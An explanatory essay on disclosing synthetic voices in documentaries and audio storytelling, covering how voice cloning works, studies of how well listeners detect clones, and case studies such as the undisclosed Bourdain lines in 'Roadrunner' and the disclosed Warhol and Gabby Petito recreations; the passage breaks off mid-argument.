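# Disclosure of Synthetic Voices in Documentary, Journalism and Audio Storytelling

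## What a synthetic voice is and how its use can be disclosed

A synthetic voice is speech that a computer model produces. A voice clone is a synthetic voice that imitates one identifiable person, living or dead. Using a clone to make a dead person appear to speak is called posthumous voice recreation. Automated telephone lines have used synthetic voices since the 1990s, and digital assistants such as Siri made them familiar in the early 2010s. Documentary makers, news publishers, radio stations and podcasters have since used them to read articles aloud, present programmes and sometimes recreate the voices of dead people.

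Disclosure means telling the audience that a voice is synthetic, in a form they can perceive without special tools. For decades there was little need for it because most people could tell by listening. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, describes the latest gain in naturalness as a step change because listeners may now believe they are hearing a person. Audiences therefore rely increasingly on the maker to tell them when a voice is synthetic.

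### How the methods work

Text-to-speech turns written words into speech. The traditional system has three parts. A front end determines how to pronounce the text, so that "£1.99" becomes "one pound ninety-nine". An acoustic model, trained on recordings paired with their transcripts, predicts how the sentence should sound, including its pitch and timing. A waveform generator turns that prediction into audio.

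Newer systems are designed like the language models behind chatbots. They represent sound as a sequence of short coded units and predict each unit from the text and the units before it, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. According to King, training one can take tens of thousands of hours of speech, which companies gather from YouTube, podcast feeds and audiobooks. There are many ways to say "I like apples", and the model picks one at random from the range it has learned. The same script therefore comes out differently each time, occasionally with a wrong word, so someone has to check the takes or run them through speech recognition software.

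There are two ways to clone a voice, which means making a synthetic voice sound like a particular person. The quicker way is to give a trained model a short sample of the person's voice to imitate, without retraining the model. The slower way is to retrain it on more recordings of that person. ElevenLabs, which sells both kinds of clone, recommends one to two minutes of good audio for a quick clone and 30 to 180 minutes for a retrained one. BeyondWords, whose tools let publishers clone the voices of their journalists and podcast hosts, also asks for at least 30 minutes for its higher-quality clones.

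Some research systems can clone a voice from three seconds of recorded speech, but a sample that short limits what they can reproduce. King found that VALL-E, a well-known system, could not reproduce Scottish accents in its published demonstrations. A longer sample does not always help. *Alania-2* (2026), a paper on a Turkish system, recommends 20 to 30 seconds. When the researchers supplied a full minute, the cloning failed, with a character error rate of 47%.

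The sample also shapes how the clone speaks. ElevenLabs warns customers that a clone will copy their pauses, deep breaths and "uhms". A quick clone made from calm narration may sound different when expressing strong emotion, according to ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning*. A producer cloning a dead person's voice can use only existing recordings, so a clone built from lectures will probably sound like someone lecturing.

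In voice conversion, a human performs the words and a model changes the sound into another person's voice. One part of the system extracts what the performer said, and another regenerates it in the target speaker's voice. The separation is never complete because pitch and timing convey the speaker's identity as well as the sentence, so traces of the performer can remain in the output.

The Ukrainian company Respeecher used this method to recreate Darth Vader's voice for the television series *Obi-Wan Kenobi*. Its chief technology officer, Dmytro Bielievtsov, explained in Science Friday's *How To Digitally Recreate Darth Vader's Voice From A War Zone* (2022) that the system keeps the actor's words, intonation and level of excitement, including any whispering. It replaces the timbre and small habits such as a peculiar "s". Twenty to thirty minutes of excellent recordings of the target voice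 are enough, but with old archive material the company prefers an hour or two, so that it can select a usable half hour. Respeecher also asks for recordings of the actor, and wants both sets to cover the emotional range of the finished scene.

Models can also edit speech by replacing a few words in a genuine recording. This may be the most delicate use for factual programmes, because most of what the listener hears is authentic.

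People still do part of the work in all of these methods. With text-to-speech, somebody chooses the words and the voice, listens to the results and throws out the bad ones. Voice conversion also involves an acting performance. A credit that reads only "AI voice" covers both methods, so the audience can't tell from it how much of what moved them came from an actor.

### Four questions about any synthetic voice

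When people argue about synthetic voices, they tend to conflate four questions: whose voice it is, who wrote the words, who gave permission, and what the audience was told. To see how these differ, suppose that a radio documentary about a dead novelist includes a letter she wrote to her sister, which her heirs have allowed the producers to quote. The letter could be read by an actor, by a generic synthetic voice that imitates no particular person, or by a clone of the novelist's voice made from old interviews.

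The novelist wrote the words in all three versions, but the voices differ. The actor reads in the actor's own voice. The generic voice belongs to no identifiable person, although its model was trained on recordings of many people. The clone sounds like the novelist, who may never have read the letter aloud. Voice conversion would make it even harder to say whose voice the listener hears, because it would give an actor's performance the novelist's timbre.

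Permission to quote the letter covers its words but may not cover speaking them in her voice, and she cannot be asked. Cloning companies have designed their safeguards for living speakers. ElevenLabs lets customers make a retrained clone only of their own voice, and checks that they are present and speaking. The company concedes that this check cannot guarantee that the uploaded recordings belong to the customer. A dead person cannot take the check, so somebody else has to give permission for a posthumous clone, and people may disagree about who that is.

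Actors have read letters on the radio for generations, and few listeners would mistake an actor for the letter's writer, even without a credit. But if a programme uses a clone of a novelist's voice to read her letter and doesn't say so, a reasonable listener will conclude that she recorded it herself and that the producers found the tape. The listener would then believe something false about the historical record, even though every word of the letter is genuine. The announcement "this programme uses an AI voice" would be true of both a generic synthetic voice and the clone, but it would leave out the important fact that the clone imitates the novelist.

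A good answer to one question does not settle the others. The heirs might agree to a clone that the producers then use to mislead the public, or they might be appalled by one that the producers announce at the start. If the producers had a chatbot write a new letter in her style, most people would consider this much more serious, even if permission and disclosure were unchanged. *Roadrunner*, the documentary about the late chef Anthony Bourdain, became a reference point chiefly over the fourth question, because the audience did not know that three of its lines were in a clone of his voice.

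### Where a disclosure can go, and who notices it

Makers have several places to put a notice, and each reaches a different part of the audience.

| Form | Who notices it | Who misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken notice (audible disclosure) | Anyone listening at that moment | People who join later or hear only a clip |
| On-screen text | Viewers looking at the picture | Radio and podcast audiences; people following a film by ear |
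| End credits | Viewers who stay and read | Anyone who leaves or skips to the next programme |
| Programme notes | People who open the episode's page | People who just press play |
| Metadata tag (a label stored with the file or feed) | Users of apps that display it | Users of every other app |
| Watermark (a hidden signal in the audio) | Software that can detect it | Every unaided listener |

Synthetic voices are harder to label in audio than in video. A caption can stay on screen for as long as the voice is speaking, but a spoken notice takes up programme time, so it has to come before the voice, after it or partway through. Listeners can miss the notice if they tune in late or hear only a thirty-second clip from the middle of the programme on social media. Those who listen while driving or cooking may not see a disclosure in the programme notes either.

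The European Union's voluntary code on labelling AI content, published in June 2026, calls for a spoken disclaimer in plain language and repeated reminders in longer formats, according to eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels*. Reminders help people who join late, but they do little for people who hear only a short clip, unless the clip includes one. A producer can make that more likely by writing the disclosure into the narration, right next to the synthetic voice, where it is harder to cut away. This interrupts the programme just when the voice was supposed to move people, and labels may also affect how far listeners trust the programme.

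A watermark alone does not meet the definition of disclosure, because listeners can't perceive it. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the EU code makes providers, the companies that develop AI systems, responsible for marking and detection, and deployers, such as a broadcaster using one of those systems, responsible for labels for the audience. The law firm Philip Lee notes that providers must also offer a tool for checking whether content came from their own system, free of charge to most users. The tool is useful to a journalist or a rival broadcaster, but an ordinary listener would first have to suspect that the voice was synthetic and then guess which provider's tool to try.

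### How well listeners can tell unaided

Such suspicion is unreliable. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested 604 listeners with ElevenLabs' quick clones of 220 American speakers. In one test, 304 listeners heard two clips in a row and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was its clone, they said yes about 80% of the time. The typical listener said yes to only 11% of pairs of different people with similar voices, so listeners were not just saying yes to everything. The other 300 heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, where guessing would have scored 50%.

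The clips averaged about five seconds. Listeners were more accurate on longer clips and on unscripted speech. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 76.7% for unscripted clips and 56.7% for scripted ones, but the follow-up could not separate the effect of the script from the effect of length. Documentary narration is scripted, which may lower accuracy, but it usually runs for longer than five seconds, which may raise it.

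How often listeners mistake a synthetic voice for a human one depends on the type of voice. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, each with 50 British listeners, using single sentences and clones made from about four minutes of speech. In the last experiment, which mixed all the types, listeners labelled 72% of the real voices as human, 70% of the clones and only 39% of the generic synthetic voices. By these figures, listeners would often recognise the generic voice reading the novelist's letter as synthetic, but would usually take the clone for human. The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from every recording, including the real ones, which took away some possible clues. Producers often clean up narration too, so the test may be closer to broadcast conditions than this editing suggests.

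Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*. They played voices from the same collection, once each, to 172 people aged 18 to 30, who classified 54% of the voices correctly, compared with 65% of a set of faces. Participants' confidence in their judgments of voices did not predict whether they were right.

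In the largest of these studies, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online listening game covering 138 speech systems. Players identified 71.2% of the fakes, about the same as in a 2021 version of the game, but only 61.3% of those from commercial systems, which a broadcaster would be most likely to buy. Accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1% between the two versions, which Müller and Choong interpret as growing distrust of authentic recordings. The players were self-selected and the two games used different fakes, so some of the drop may come from the material. Lavan and colleagues saw a similar difference within a single month. Listeners labelled 81% of the real voices as human when the alternatives were generic synthetic voices, but another group labelled only 62% of the same recordings as human when the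 alternatives were clones. Convincing fakes seem to make people doubt whatever they hear alongside them. Producers who use only real recordings therefore also have a stake in disclosure, because undisclosed clones elsewhere can make those recordings less credible.

Cloned voices are easier to identify when listeners can compare them with the real recording, which documentary audiences never can. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) played listeners a real recording and its clone side by side. Even for the best of the open systems tested, listeners picked the clone as the real one in only 27% to 36% of rounds. There were just three listeners, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The listeners noticed that the clones lacked background sounds, such as other people talking in the room.

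Training helps listeners detect synthetic voices modestly at best. In Müller and Choong's game, which revealed the answer after each round, players' accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after fifteen. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but did not make them better at identifying those voices.

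Nearly all of these listeners knew that some of the voices would be fake and were trying to catch them. Someone absorbed in a film isn't expecting fake voices or listening for them, and would probably score lower. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that many earlier studies put accuracy on voice clones between 60% and 80%. The lowest figure it found was 16%, for recordings that mix real and fake speech, as a documentary does when it adds a few cloned lines to genuine archive audio.

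## Roadrunner: three undisclosed lines in Anthony Bourdain's voice

For *Roadrunner: A Film About Anthony Bourdain* (2021), the director Morgan Neville built much of the narration from genuine recordings of Bourdain and added three quotations in a clone of his voice, without telling the audience. Bourdain was an American chef who became famous at 43 with his memoir *Kitchen Confidential* and later presented food and travel programmes, the last of them CNN's *Parts Unknown*. He died by suicide in June 2018, aged 61. CNN approached Neville, an Oscar-winning documentary director, to make the film.

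### How Neville made the lines

Neville thought it would feel odd to make a film about Bourdain without having him narrate it in some way. In /Film's *'Roadrunner' Features Some Anthony Bourdain Voiceovers Created Using Artificial Intelligence*, an interview published the day before the release, he named *Sunset Boulevard*, which is narrated by a dead man, as his model. He had the voice-over sessions from Bourdain's programmes, along with audiobooks, podcasts and radio interviews. His team entered every substantial line into a 500-page spreadsheet sorted by theme. Some passages he wanted existed only in writing, so he commissioned a clone of Bourdain's voice to read them.

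Creating the synthetic voice took months. Neville told GQ, in remarks quoted by NAB Amplify, that he had supplied more than ten hours of recordings and tried four companies before choosing one. The Ringer (2021) reports 12 hours. Either amount is several times what ElevenLabs now recommends for a retrained clone. Neville also had to decide which version of Bourdain's voice to copy, because his narrating voice differed from his speaking voice and had changed a great deal over the years. The 118-minute film contains 45 seconds of the finished lines in total, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI deepfakes of Anthony Bourdain’s voice are only a taste* (2021).

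### Rosner's question

Late in the film, the artist David Choe, a friend of Bourdain's, reads aloud an email from Bourdain. Choe's voice then gives way to Bourdain's: "You are successful, and I am successful, and I'm wondering: Are you happy?" Gawker's *Let Anthony Bourdain Rest* pointed out that the line also appears in the trailer.

Helen Rosner, who wrote about the film for The New Yorker, watched an advance copy and noted two or three dozen moments to ask Neville about, including the one where Bourdain is suddenly reading a private email. In Today in Tabs' *Open Thread*, an interview about her article, she recalled Neville saying he was glad she had asked, because nobody else had brought it up. The film had premiered at the Tribeca festival about a month before her article appeared.

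Neville told Rosner that he had wanted Bourdain's voice for three quotations of which no recordings existed, so he had used an AI model to produce them. Viewers probably could not identify the other two lines, he said, "and you're not going to know." He joked, "We can have a documentary-ethics panel about it later," according to Limbong's NPR report, *Artificial Intelligence Brought Anthony Bourdain's Voice Back To Life. Should It Have?* Rosner's article came out on July 15, 2021, the day before the film opened in American cinemas.

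Rosner does not describe hearing anything wrong with the voice reading the email. She asked about it because it was hard to see why Bourdain would have recorded it. The other two lines may have given viewers no such clue. Neville told /Film that he had used the clone for things Bourdain wrote in books and articles, and Bourdain, who recorded his own audiobooks, could easily have read those aloud. Neville has publicly identified only the email, but in the Wired article *Are These the Hidden Deepfakes in the Anthony Bourdain Movie?*, Simonite explained which clips he suspected and why.

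In *Did Anthony Bourdain Actually Say That?*, an IPilogue contributor describes going to the film knowing about the clone and expecting to spot it easily, but getting caught up in the story and being unable to. The writer later heard the email line by itself in a television news report and thought it was a poor likeness. This is one person's experience, but it fits the suspicion that people absorbed in a film are worse at spotting cloned voices than listeners in a test.

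Neville was open with journalists about the synthetic voice. He volunteered it to /Film's interviewer, who had not noticed it, and gave him an example off the record. But viewers who had not read any of these interviews had no way to find out.

### Who gave permission

Neville told GQ that he had checked with Bourdain's "widow and his literary executor", and they had answered, "Tony would have been cool with that." He seemed to mean Ottavia Busia-Bourdain, Bourdain's second wife and the mother of his daughter, who had separated from him before his death. On the morning the film opened, she wrote on Twitter that she "certainly was NOT the one who said" that. The A.V. Club's *Ottavia Bourdain denies giving permission to recreate Anthony Bourdain's voice* reports that she had told another user the day before that she had given an interview and supplied some footage, but otherwise had not really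 been involved.

The A.V. Club and Rosner both read her statement as a denial that she had given permission. Her denial was slightly narrower. She denied giving the answer Neville reported, but did not say whether he had ever raised the subject with her. Neville's next statement, to Variety, claimed "the blessing of his estate and literary agent" and did not mention Bourdain's widow. The Ringer described this as walking back his earlier claim.

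Even undisputed, that blessing would have settled little, because a literary agent's authority over a writer's texts need not extend to his voice. Bourdain left thousands of pages and hundreds of hours of tape, but apparently no instructions about recreating his voice.

### The case for Neville

Neville's first defence is that all the words were Bourdain's. "We weren't putting words in his mouth," he told /Film. The critic Jason Sheehan, who had reviewed the film for NPR before the news broke, thought this mattered a great deal. He compared the clone to the actor Sam Waterston reading Abraham Lincoln's letters in Ken Burns's documentary *The Civil War*. He told Limbong that it would be a problem if Burns had made Waterston's Lincoln praise the new Subaru Outback, but that Neville had done nothing of the kind. William Little, a media scholar at the University of Virginia, made a similar point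 in UVA Today's *Parts Unknown*, saying that Bourdain had "said" the words, though only in writing.

Audiences also accept many liberties from documentary makers, who stage re-enactments, commission animation and edit interviews heavily. Rosner regarded the voice clone as another such tool, and mentioned the director Werner Herzog's idea of "ecstatic truth", that a film can be true to its subject without sticking to fact. She added that Bourdain had staged many scenes in his own programmes.

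Ordinary editing may be the most useful comparison for Neville. The genuine narration in *Roadrunner* comes from recordings Bourdain made over many years for other purposes. An editor who lays a remark about a bad meal over pictures of a failing marriage can mislead viewers badly without using any synthetic audio. An accurate quotation in a cloned voice looks fairly harmless by comparison. According to a University of Notre Dame summary of Simonite's article, the filmmakers saw little difference between the clone and conventional editing.

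In fiction films, when a character opens a letter, the reader's voice often fades into the writer's, and viewers don't assume that the writer recorded the letter aloud. Neville could also defend the email scene by saying that Choe's voice fading into Bourdain's is the same device.

### Why the comparison with actors fails

Nobody could mistake Waterston's voice for Lincoln's, because Lincoln died in 1865, twelve years before Edison invented the phonograph. Viewers can also recognize most re-enactments, since they can usually see that they are watching actors or know that no camera was present. These techniques are acceptable largely because the audience can tell what they are.

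Viewers of *Roadrunner* could not tell which lines were cloned. Bailey (2021), reviewing the film for Ink 19, called the comparisons with re-enactment "increasingly nonsensical" because Neville uses Bourdain's own voice throughout. This seems right, and the genuine recordings make the clone more misleading. For most of the two hours, viewers hear real recordings of Bourdain, and each one gives them more reason to trust the next. If Neville had used a clone for the whole narration, people would at least have wondered how Bourdain could narrate a film made after his death. Instead, Neville put 45 seconds of cloned speech among real recordings, and Limbong reports that he wanted it to blend in so that audiences would never know the difference.

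The defence from film convention has the same weakness. Fading from one voice to another works as a convention when viewers know that the second voice is imaginary. Here the second voice was Bourdain's, which viewers had been hearing on tape throughout the film. Rosner, who had met and interviewed Bourdain, asked Neville where he had found the recording. The Forward's critic had wondered whether the line might be a reconstruction, and still felt "duped" on learning that it was (*The dangerous disrespect of making Anthony Bourdain speak from the dead*).

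The film also added a tone of voice to Bourdain's words, which his email didn't have. Someone reading "Are you happy?" aloud has to make it sound weary, or curious, or desperate. When Choe reads it, the audience knows that the interpretation is Choe's, but when the clone reads it, the audience hears what seems to be Bourdain's own delivery and takes it as evidence of his state of mind. That matters more than usual in a film whose second half looks for the reasons for his suicide. Neville's remarks to GQ about finding the best tone show that he and his contractors chose how the clone should sound.

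The comparison with editing is stronger. A misplaced clip can do more harm than an accurate quotation in a cloned voice, and documentary makers who cut freely are not in a strong position to object to Neville. But the subject did say the words in a misplaced clip, and a sceptical viewer can look for the original broadcast, which does not exist for the email. In the closing scene Choe defaces a mural of Bourdain, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthony Bourdain’s appetites* noted that the film also does not tell viewers that the filmmakers had commissioned the painting for that purpose.

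Neville could easily have avoided the problem by having Choe, who was already reading the email aloud, finish it. A critic whose review appeared on Portside thought it would have been more powerful to have friends and family read Bourdain's words. Rosner wished Neville had been clearer, at least in the publicity material if not with a caption during the line.

### What critics and ethicists concluded

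Most critics had filed their reviews before Rosner's article appeared, so several publicly reconsidered. Tallerico, the managing editor of RogerEbert.com, let his site's favourable review stand but added a note calling the clone a "regretful decision". The critic for Time had loved the film at first but now had too many reservations to embrace it fully. Those reservations were partly about Asia Argento, Bourdain's last girlfriend. The film discusses her at length, but Neville never asked her for an interview. Because the two controversies broke together, it is hard to say how much of the lost goodwill was due to the voice.

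The cloned lines also made some people doubt the genuine material. Rosner noticed people online who seemed to think the whole documentary was fake. The Portside critic, who knew about the clone beforehand, kept trying to sort the real voice from the copy. Neville made this worse by refusing to identify the other two lines, since any sentence in the narration might be one of them. In tests by Lavan and colleagues, listeners were similarly wary of real voices mixed with clones.

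Sheehan found the clone creepy in retrospect but did not think it wrong. Little thought Neville had broken "a tacit contract with the audience", and said he understood why people felt betrayed but was not sure he agreed. Gibson's essay for the Prindle Institute, *Will the Real Anthony Bourdain Please Stand Up?* (2021), also describes a contract built on honesty, and separates the film's honesty from the question of whether anyone should recreate a dead person's voice at all.

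If Neville had captioned each of the three lines, he would have answered the complaints about trickery but not the complaints about using a dead man's voice. The Ringer's writer, for instance, was troubled that Bourdain, who had overseen his work with great care, no longer controlled it. The Nation's *Bourdain’s Wake* compared the clone to an animatronic Bourdain at Disneyland, a comparison that would be just as apt with a caption. A consent form signed by Bourdain would have answered most of the objection to the recreation but left viewers just as deceived.

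Using the email also raised a privacy issue, though one largely separate from the cloned voice. Bourdain wrote the email to a friend, and anyone who thinks it should have stayed private ought to object equally to Choe reading it aloud on camera before the clone takes over. In *Enhanced Realism or A.I.-Generated Illusion?*, a commentary in the Journal of Media Ethics, Painter (2022) accepts that documentary makers work to different standards from journalists, but argues that they too have duties to tell the truth and respect privacy. He concludes that the news value and impact of the cloned voice did not outweigh the ethical problems. His conclusion is easier to accept because even The Ringer, which was fairly sympathetic to the film, found that the lines were not integral to its story.

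The objection to concealment is the strongest of these, because whether viewers should have known what they were hearing does not depend on what Bourdain would have wanted. His admirers argued that a man who valued authenticity would have hated the clone. Neville argued the opposite. "In the end I understood this technique was boundary-pushing," he told the Los Angeles Times. "But isn't that Bourdain?" Nobody can settle that disagreement now. The objection to the recreation itself is harder to judge from *Roadrunner*, because the film also concealed it. Later films that disclosed their recreated voices are a better test.

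### What Neville has said since

Neville was still defending the decision in February 2026, while promoting a film about Paul McCartney. In a podcast interview reported in The Daily Beast's *Director Defends Resurrecting Anthony Bourdain With AI*, he said that he had meant to honour Bourdain's irreverence, and that the clone "wasn't like a secret" to the producers or Bourdain's friends, none of whom had objected. He thought of it as "like an Easter egg", a hidden joke for attentive viewers. But Easter eggs are meant to be found, and he had told Rosner that viewers would not find these lines. Although the producers and friends knew about the clone, the film still misled its viewers.

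He also said he would hesitate to do it again and had not used the technique in a documentary since. He complained that the debate had lost its nuance because people apply the term "AI" to many things, including sound-mixing tools that have existed for decades. That is a fair point about the label, but a tool that brings out certain frequencies works on an existing recording.

Some viewers have not forgiven Neville. Dominic Lees, an AI expert, spoke at a conference on documentary ethics in autumn 2025, four years after the film and a year after archive producers published guidelines on generative AI. He said he could no longer watch a Neville documentary without thinking, "You deliberately deceived me."

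## Andy Warhol and Gabby Petito: recreated voices announced on screen

In March 2022, eight months after *Roadrunner* opened, Netflix released a documentary series that used a clone of the artist Andy Warhol's voice as its narrator and disclosed this on screen. In February 2025 it released a series about Gabby Petito, a 22-year-old American whose fiancé had killed her, which also cloned its subject's voice and disclosed this on screen. The makers of the first series had asked the Andy Warhol Foundation for permission, and the makers of the second had asked Petito's parents. Reviewers mostly accepted the Warhol clone, but the Petito clone caused an outcry.

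### The Andy Warhol Diaries

From 1976 until his death in 1987, Warhol telephoned his friend Pat Hackett almost every day and told her what he had been doing. Hackett transcribed the conversations and in 1989 published a selection as *The Andy Warhol Diaries*. The director Andrew Rossi reread the book in 2011 and decided that he wanted to hear it in Warhol's voice, "not mediated by an actor or a narrator", as he put it in Brooklyn Magazine's *Did the real Andy Warhol just stand up?*

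Resemble AI (2022), the company that cloned Warhol's voice, used only 3 minutes and 12 seconds of recordings from the 1970s and 1980s, about a tenth of the minimum that ElevenLabs now recommends for a retrained clone. The clone had to read about 30 pages of text, according to NAB Amplify. Resemble's model used the speech sounds in the recordings to predict how Warhol would have made the missing ones. Rossi could then type in a line, listen to it, and ask for changes to the emotion or pronunciation until he liked the result.

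The model could not do everything with so little material, so the actor Bill Irwin also recorded the lines, and Rossi combined his performance with the model's output. Rossi told Wired that his team had tried mixes of 75 to 80 percent AI and 15 to 20 percent Irwin, and that the balance varies through the series. It is unclear what these percentages measure, but Irwin evidently helped shape how the diaries sound. Resemble's press release does not name him and mentions only reference clips of "another speaker", which the team used to add "human-like imperfections".

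The notice appears on a title card within the first ten minutes. It reads "Andy's voice in the series is recreated using an AI program" and ends "with The Andy Warhol Foundation's permission," according to Fast Gamers' *How Is Andy Warhol Narrating ‘The Andy Warhol Diaries’?* (2022). Rossi had first contacted Resemble in 2020, before the Bourdain clone was publicly known, and NAB Amplify reports that he added the card because of the dispute over *Roadrunner*. Irish (2022), in *AI uncovers Warhol’s true voice in Netflix documentary*, also saw the card as an attempt to pre-empt criticism.

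Netflix also disclosed the recreated voice in the trailer. Rolling Stone's *Andy Warhol Reads From His Own Diaries* quotes that notice as "Andy's words are recreated", but this wording is wrong because only the voice was recreated. Hyperallergic's *An AI-Generated Andy Warhol Confides In Us* reports that the subtitles attribute the cloned lines to "AI Andy". These labels address the *Roadrunner* problem better than an opening card, because they identify each cloned line as the viewer hears it. However, they help only viewers who turn subtitles on, and neither the card nor the subtitles mention Irwin.

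Resemble requires consent for every project, but Warhol died in 1987, so someone else had to give it. Rossi spent six years negotiating with the foundation for the rights to the diaries. When he proposed the clone, Michael Dayton Hermann, the foundation's head of licensing, thought it "as bold as it is smart". The foundation licenses Warhol's work, so it is hardly a neutral judge of what he would have wanted, but Rossi also had some evidence from Warhol himself. He pointed out to Lee, in *Andrew Rossi’s New Docuseries Brings Andy Warhol’s Private Diaries to Life*, that Warhol had wanted the diaries published after his death. Warhol had also said repeatedly that he would like to be a machine, and in 1982 he had enlisted a Disney veteran to build a robot version of him. None of this is consent to a voice clone, but it suggests that he might have tried one himself.

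Most reviewers liked Warhol's recreated voice. The Art News review quoted by NAB Amplify called it "surprisingly moving", and Daniel Fienberg of The Hollywood Reporter wrote that it never gave the illusion of a real person but suited Warhol's flat manner. POV Magazine's *The Andy Warhol Diaries Explores the Man in the Machine* doubted that anyone could have brought the diaries to the screen faithfully without it.

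The objections came from people who knew Warhol or his work well. Yablonsky (2022), in *Netflix's Andy Warhol Diaries has taken the art world by storm*, reports that the voice irritated Bob Colacello, who edited Warhol's magazine *Interview* for a dozen years. The curator Donna De Salvo agreed with another of Warhol's colleagues that viewers get used to it, but she missed his deadpan humour. "You only ever knew what Warhol meant by his tone," she said, and she heard no feeling at all in the clone. The title card does not answer this serious complaint, because viewers learn from it that the voice is synthetic but not which of its qualities belonged to Warhol. Someone who has never heard him joke might conclude from the narration that he never did.

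### American Murder: Gabby Petito

In the summer of 2021, Petito was travelling across the United States in a van with her fiancé, Brian Laundrie, and filming the trip, hoping to become a travel influencer. He killed her that August and later killed himself, leaving a written confession. The case was famous before anyone made a documentary about it. After Petito's disappearance made the news, a YouTube video she had posted went from a few hundred views to more than seven million.

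The three-part series came out on February 17, 2025. Its directors, Julia Willoughby Nason and Michael Gasparro, wanted to tell the story in Petito's own words, and her parents gave them her phone, diaries and computer. Netflix's own feature, *How Documentarians Are Redefining True Crime Narratives* (Fequiere, 2025), adds that the family's archive included her artwork and the raw video she had shot on the road. In Boston 25 News' *Brian Laundrie's family responds to Netflix's new Gabby Petito docuseries*, Gasparro said that he and Nason had told the family they were considering using AI and "got the go-ahead". The film-makers built the clone from the audio of Petito's existing videos.

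Gasparro's reasons for using the recreated voice were that Petito had written so much that she could almost narrate the series herself, and that, as an aspiring influencer, she had already shared a great deal of herself publicly. Nason hoped that "her words and her voice" would help viewers recognise how hard it can be to leave an abusive relationship.

According to The Independent's *Gabby Petito’s parents speak out about controversial use of AI*, a notice in the first episode says that Petito's "journal entries and text messages are brought to life in this series ..." An extract from her journal follows. Newser's *Netflix Takes Flak Over Use of AI for Gabby Petito's Voice*, citing Vulture, puts the notice about 20 minutes into the episode, and The Express Tribune gives a similar time, but Tangermann, in *Consent No More*, places it in the opening credits. The precise timings are more convincing.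 Putting the notice just before the journal extract would also make sense, although anyone who started with the second episode would miss it. Newser began its story by suggesting that readers may have thought Petito sounded a little different, as if some of them had watched the series without realising why.

The wording is less candid than Warhol's title card. It does not contain the term "AI", and "in her own voice" is misleading because Petito never recorded these passages. The sentence that the press quoted also omits the family's permission, which viewers had to learn of from interviews. It improves on the Warhol card only by specifying which material the clone reads.

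Petito's mother, Nichole Schmidt, had agreed to the clone but did not like hearing it. "I think it's weird," she told The Independent, adding that to people who knew her daughter's real voice it was "a little off" and hard to hear. Petito's stepfather, Jim Schmidt, said hearing her upset him whether the voice was AI or real. Neither accused the film-makers of misleading them, but they found the result harder to live with than the idea they had agreed to. Producers could make this less likely by playing relatives a finished passage before asking for a final answer.

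Some viewers praised the series for giving life to Petito's words, while others found the clone "creepy" or "disrespectful". NBC New York's *Gabby Petito's AI-faked voice in new Netflix documentary sparks viewer backlash* reports that a TikTok video calling it a "step too far" drew nearly 500,000 views within days. One viewer wrote on X that the parents' permission "doesn't make it feel any better", because Petito's voice had been taken from her and the series had replaced it with a monotone. Another viewer, cited in Dexerto's *Netflix slammed for using AI to ‘violate’ Gabby Petito in American Murder*, complained about the precedent for future documentaries.

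### Shirer and Shackleton

Two 2024 documentaries cloned dead people's voices with much less trouble, so they can help explain what went wrong with the clone of Petito's voice.

*Hitler and the Nazis: Evil on Trial*, a six-part Netflix series directed by Joe Berlinger, is narrated in part by William L. Shirer, an American correspondent who watched Hitler's rise and later wrote *The Rise and Fall of the Third Reich*. Shirer died in 1993. Reason's *Evil on Trial Seeks To Reach A Younger Audience* describes a clone of his voice reciting passages from his books alongside audio of the real man. Salon (2024) reports that his family gave its blessing. Coverage of the series mentioned the clone openly, as JTA did when asking Berlinger about Shirer's role.

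Berlinger, like Neville, mixed cloned and genuine recordings, so even a viewer who knows about the clone has to work out whether they are hearing it or the real Shirer. The critic at agoodmovietowatch found the clone "strangely, unfittingly mechanical" and thought an actor would have been enough. This criticism was about craft and was milder than what people wrote about Petito.

*Endurance*, a National Geographic film, tells the story of Ernest Shackleton's Antarctic expedition, which lost its ship in the ice, and of the modern search for the wreck. Its directors had Respeecher recreate the voices of Shackleton and six of his men to read from their diaries. The company used voice conversion, so performers had to read the diaries first. Its only recording of Shackleton was three and a half minutes long, on a wax cylinder, and it spent three months working out how to use it, according to The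 Irish Times' *Listen* (2024). Respeecher normally asks for several times as much audio. The crew members had given recorded interviews later in life.

The film-makers publicised all this as an achievement, but they overstated it. Chai Vasarhelyi, one of the directors, told TechSpective's *‘Endurance’ Is A Journey Across Time And Technology* (2024) that viewers hear "the actual voices of Shackleton and his men". The synopsis on Rotten Tomatoes' *Endurance* mentions AI tools and then, in the same sentence, also promises "the actual voices". Like "in her own voice", this wording tells readers about the technology but misleads them about what it produced, which was a modern performance with Shackleton's timbre.

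Few people seem to have objected to the recreated voices. The UK Antarctic Heritage Trust's *Endurance film review* welcomed them as a first for adventure documentaries. But Rotten Tomatoes lists only ten reviews of the film, 70% of them favourable, and fewer than 50 audience ratings, so the lack of controversy is only weak evidence that viewers approved.

### Why a notice and the family's permission were not enough

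Most critics of the Petito series objected to the recreated voice, which the notice had disclosed, rather than to being deceived. One viewer accused the film-makers of putting words in Petito's mouth "that she didn't actually speak", while Gasparro said that they had represented her writing exactly. Both can be right, since Petito wrote the words but never recorded them. Fidelity to the text cannot explain why the two series were received differently, because Hackett had cut Warhol's diaries from some 20,000 pages to about 800. Neither series invented words for its subject, unlike the Kraków radio station, which invented words for a dead poet.

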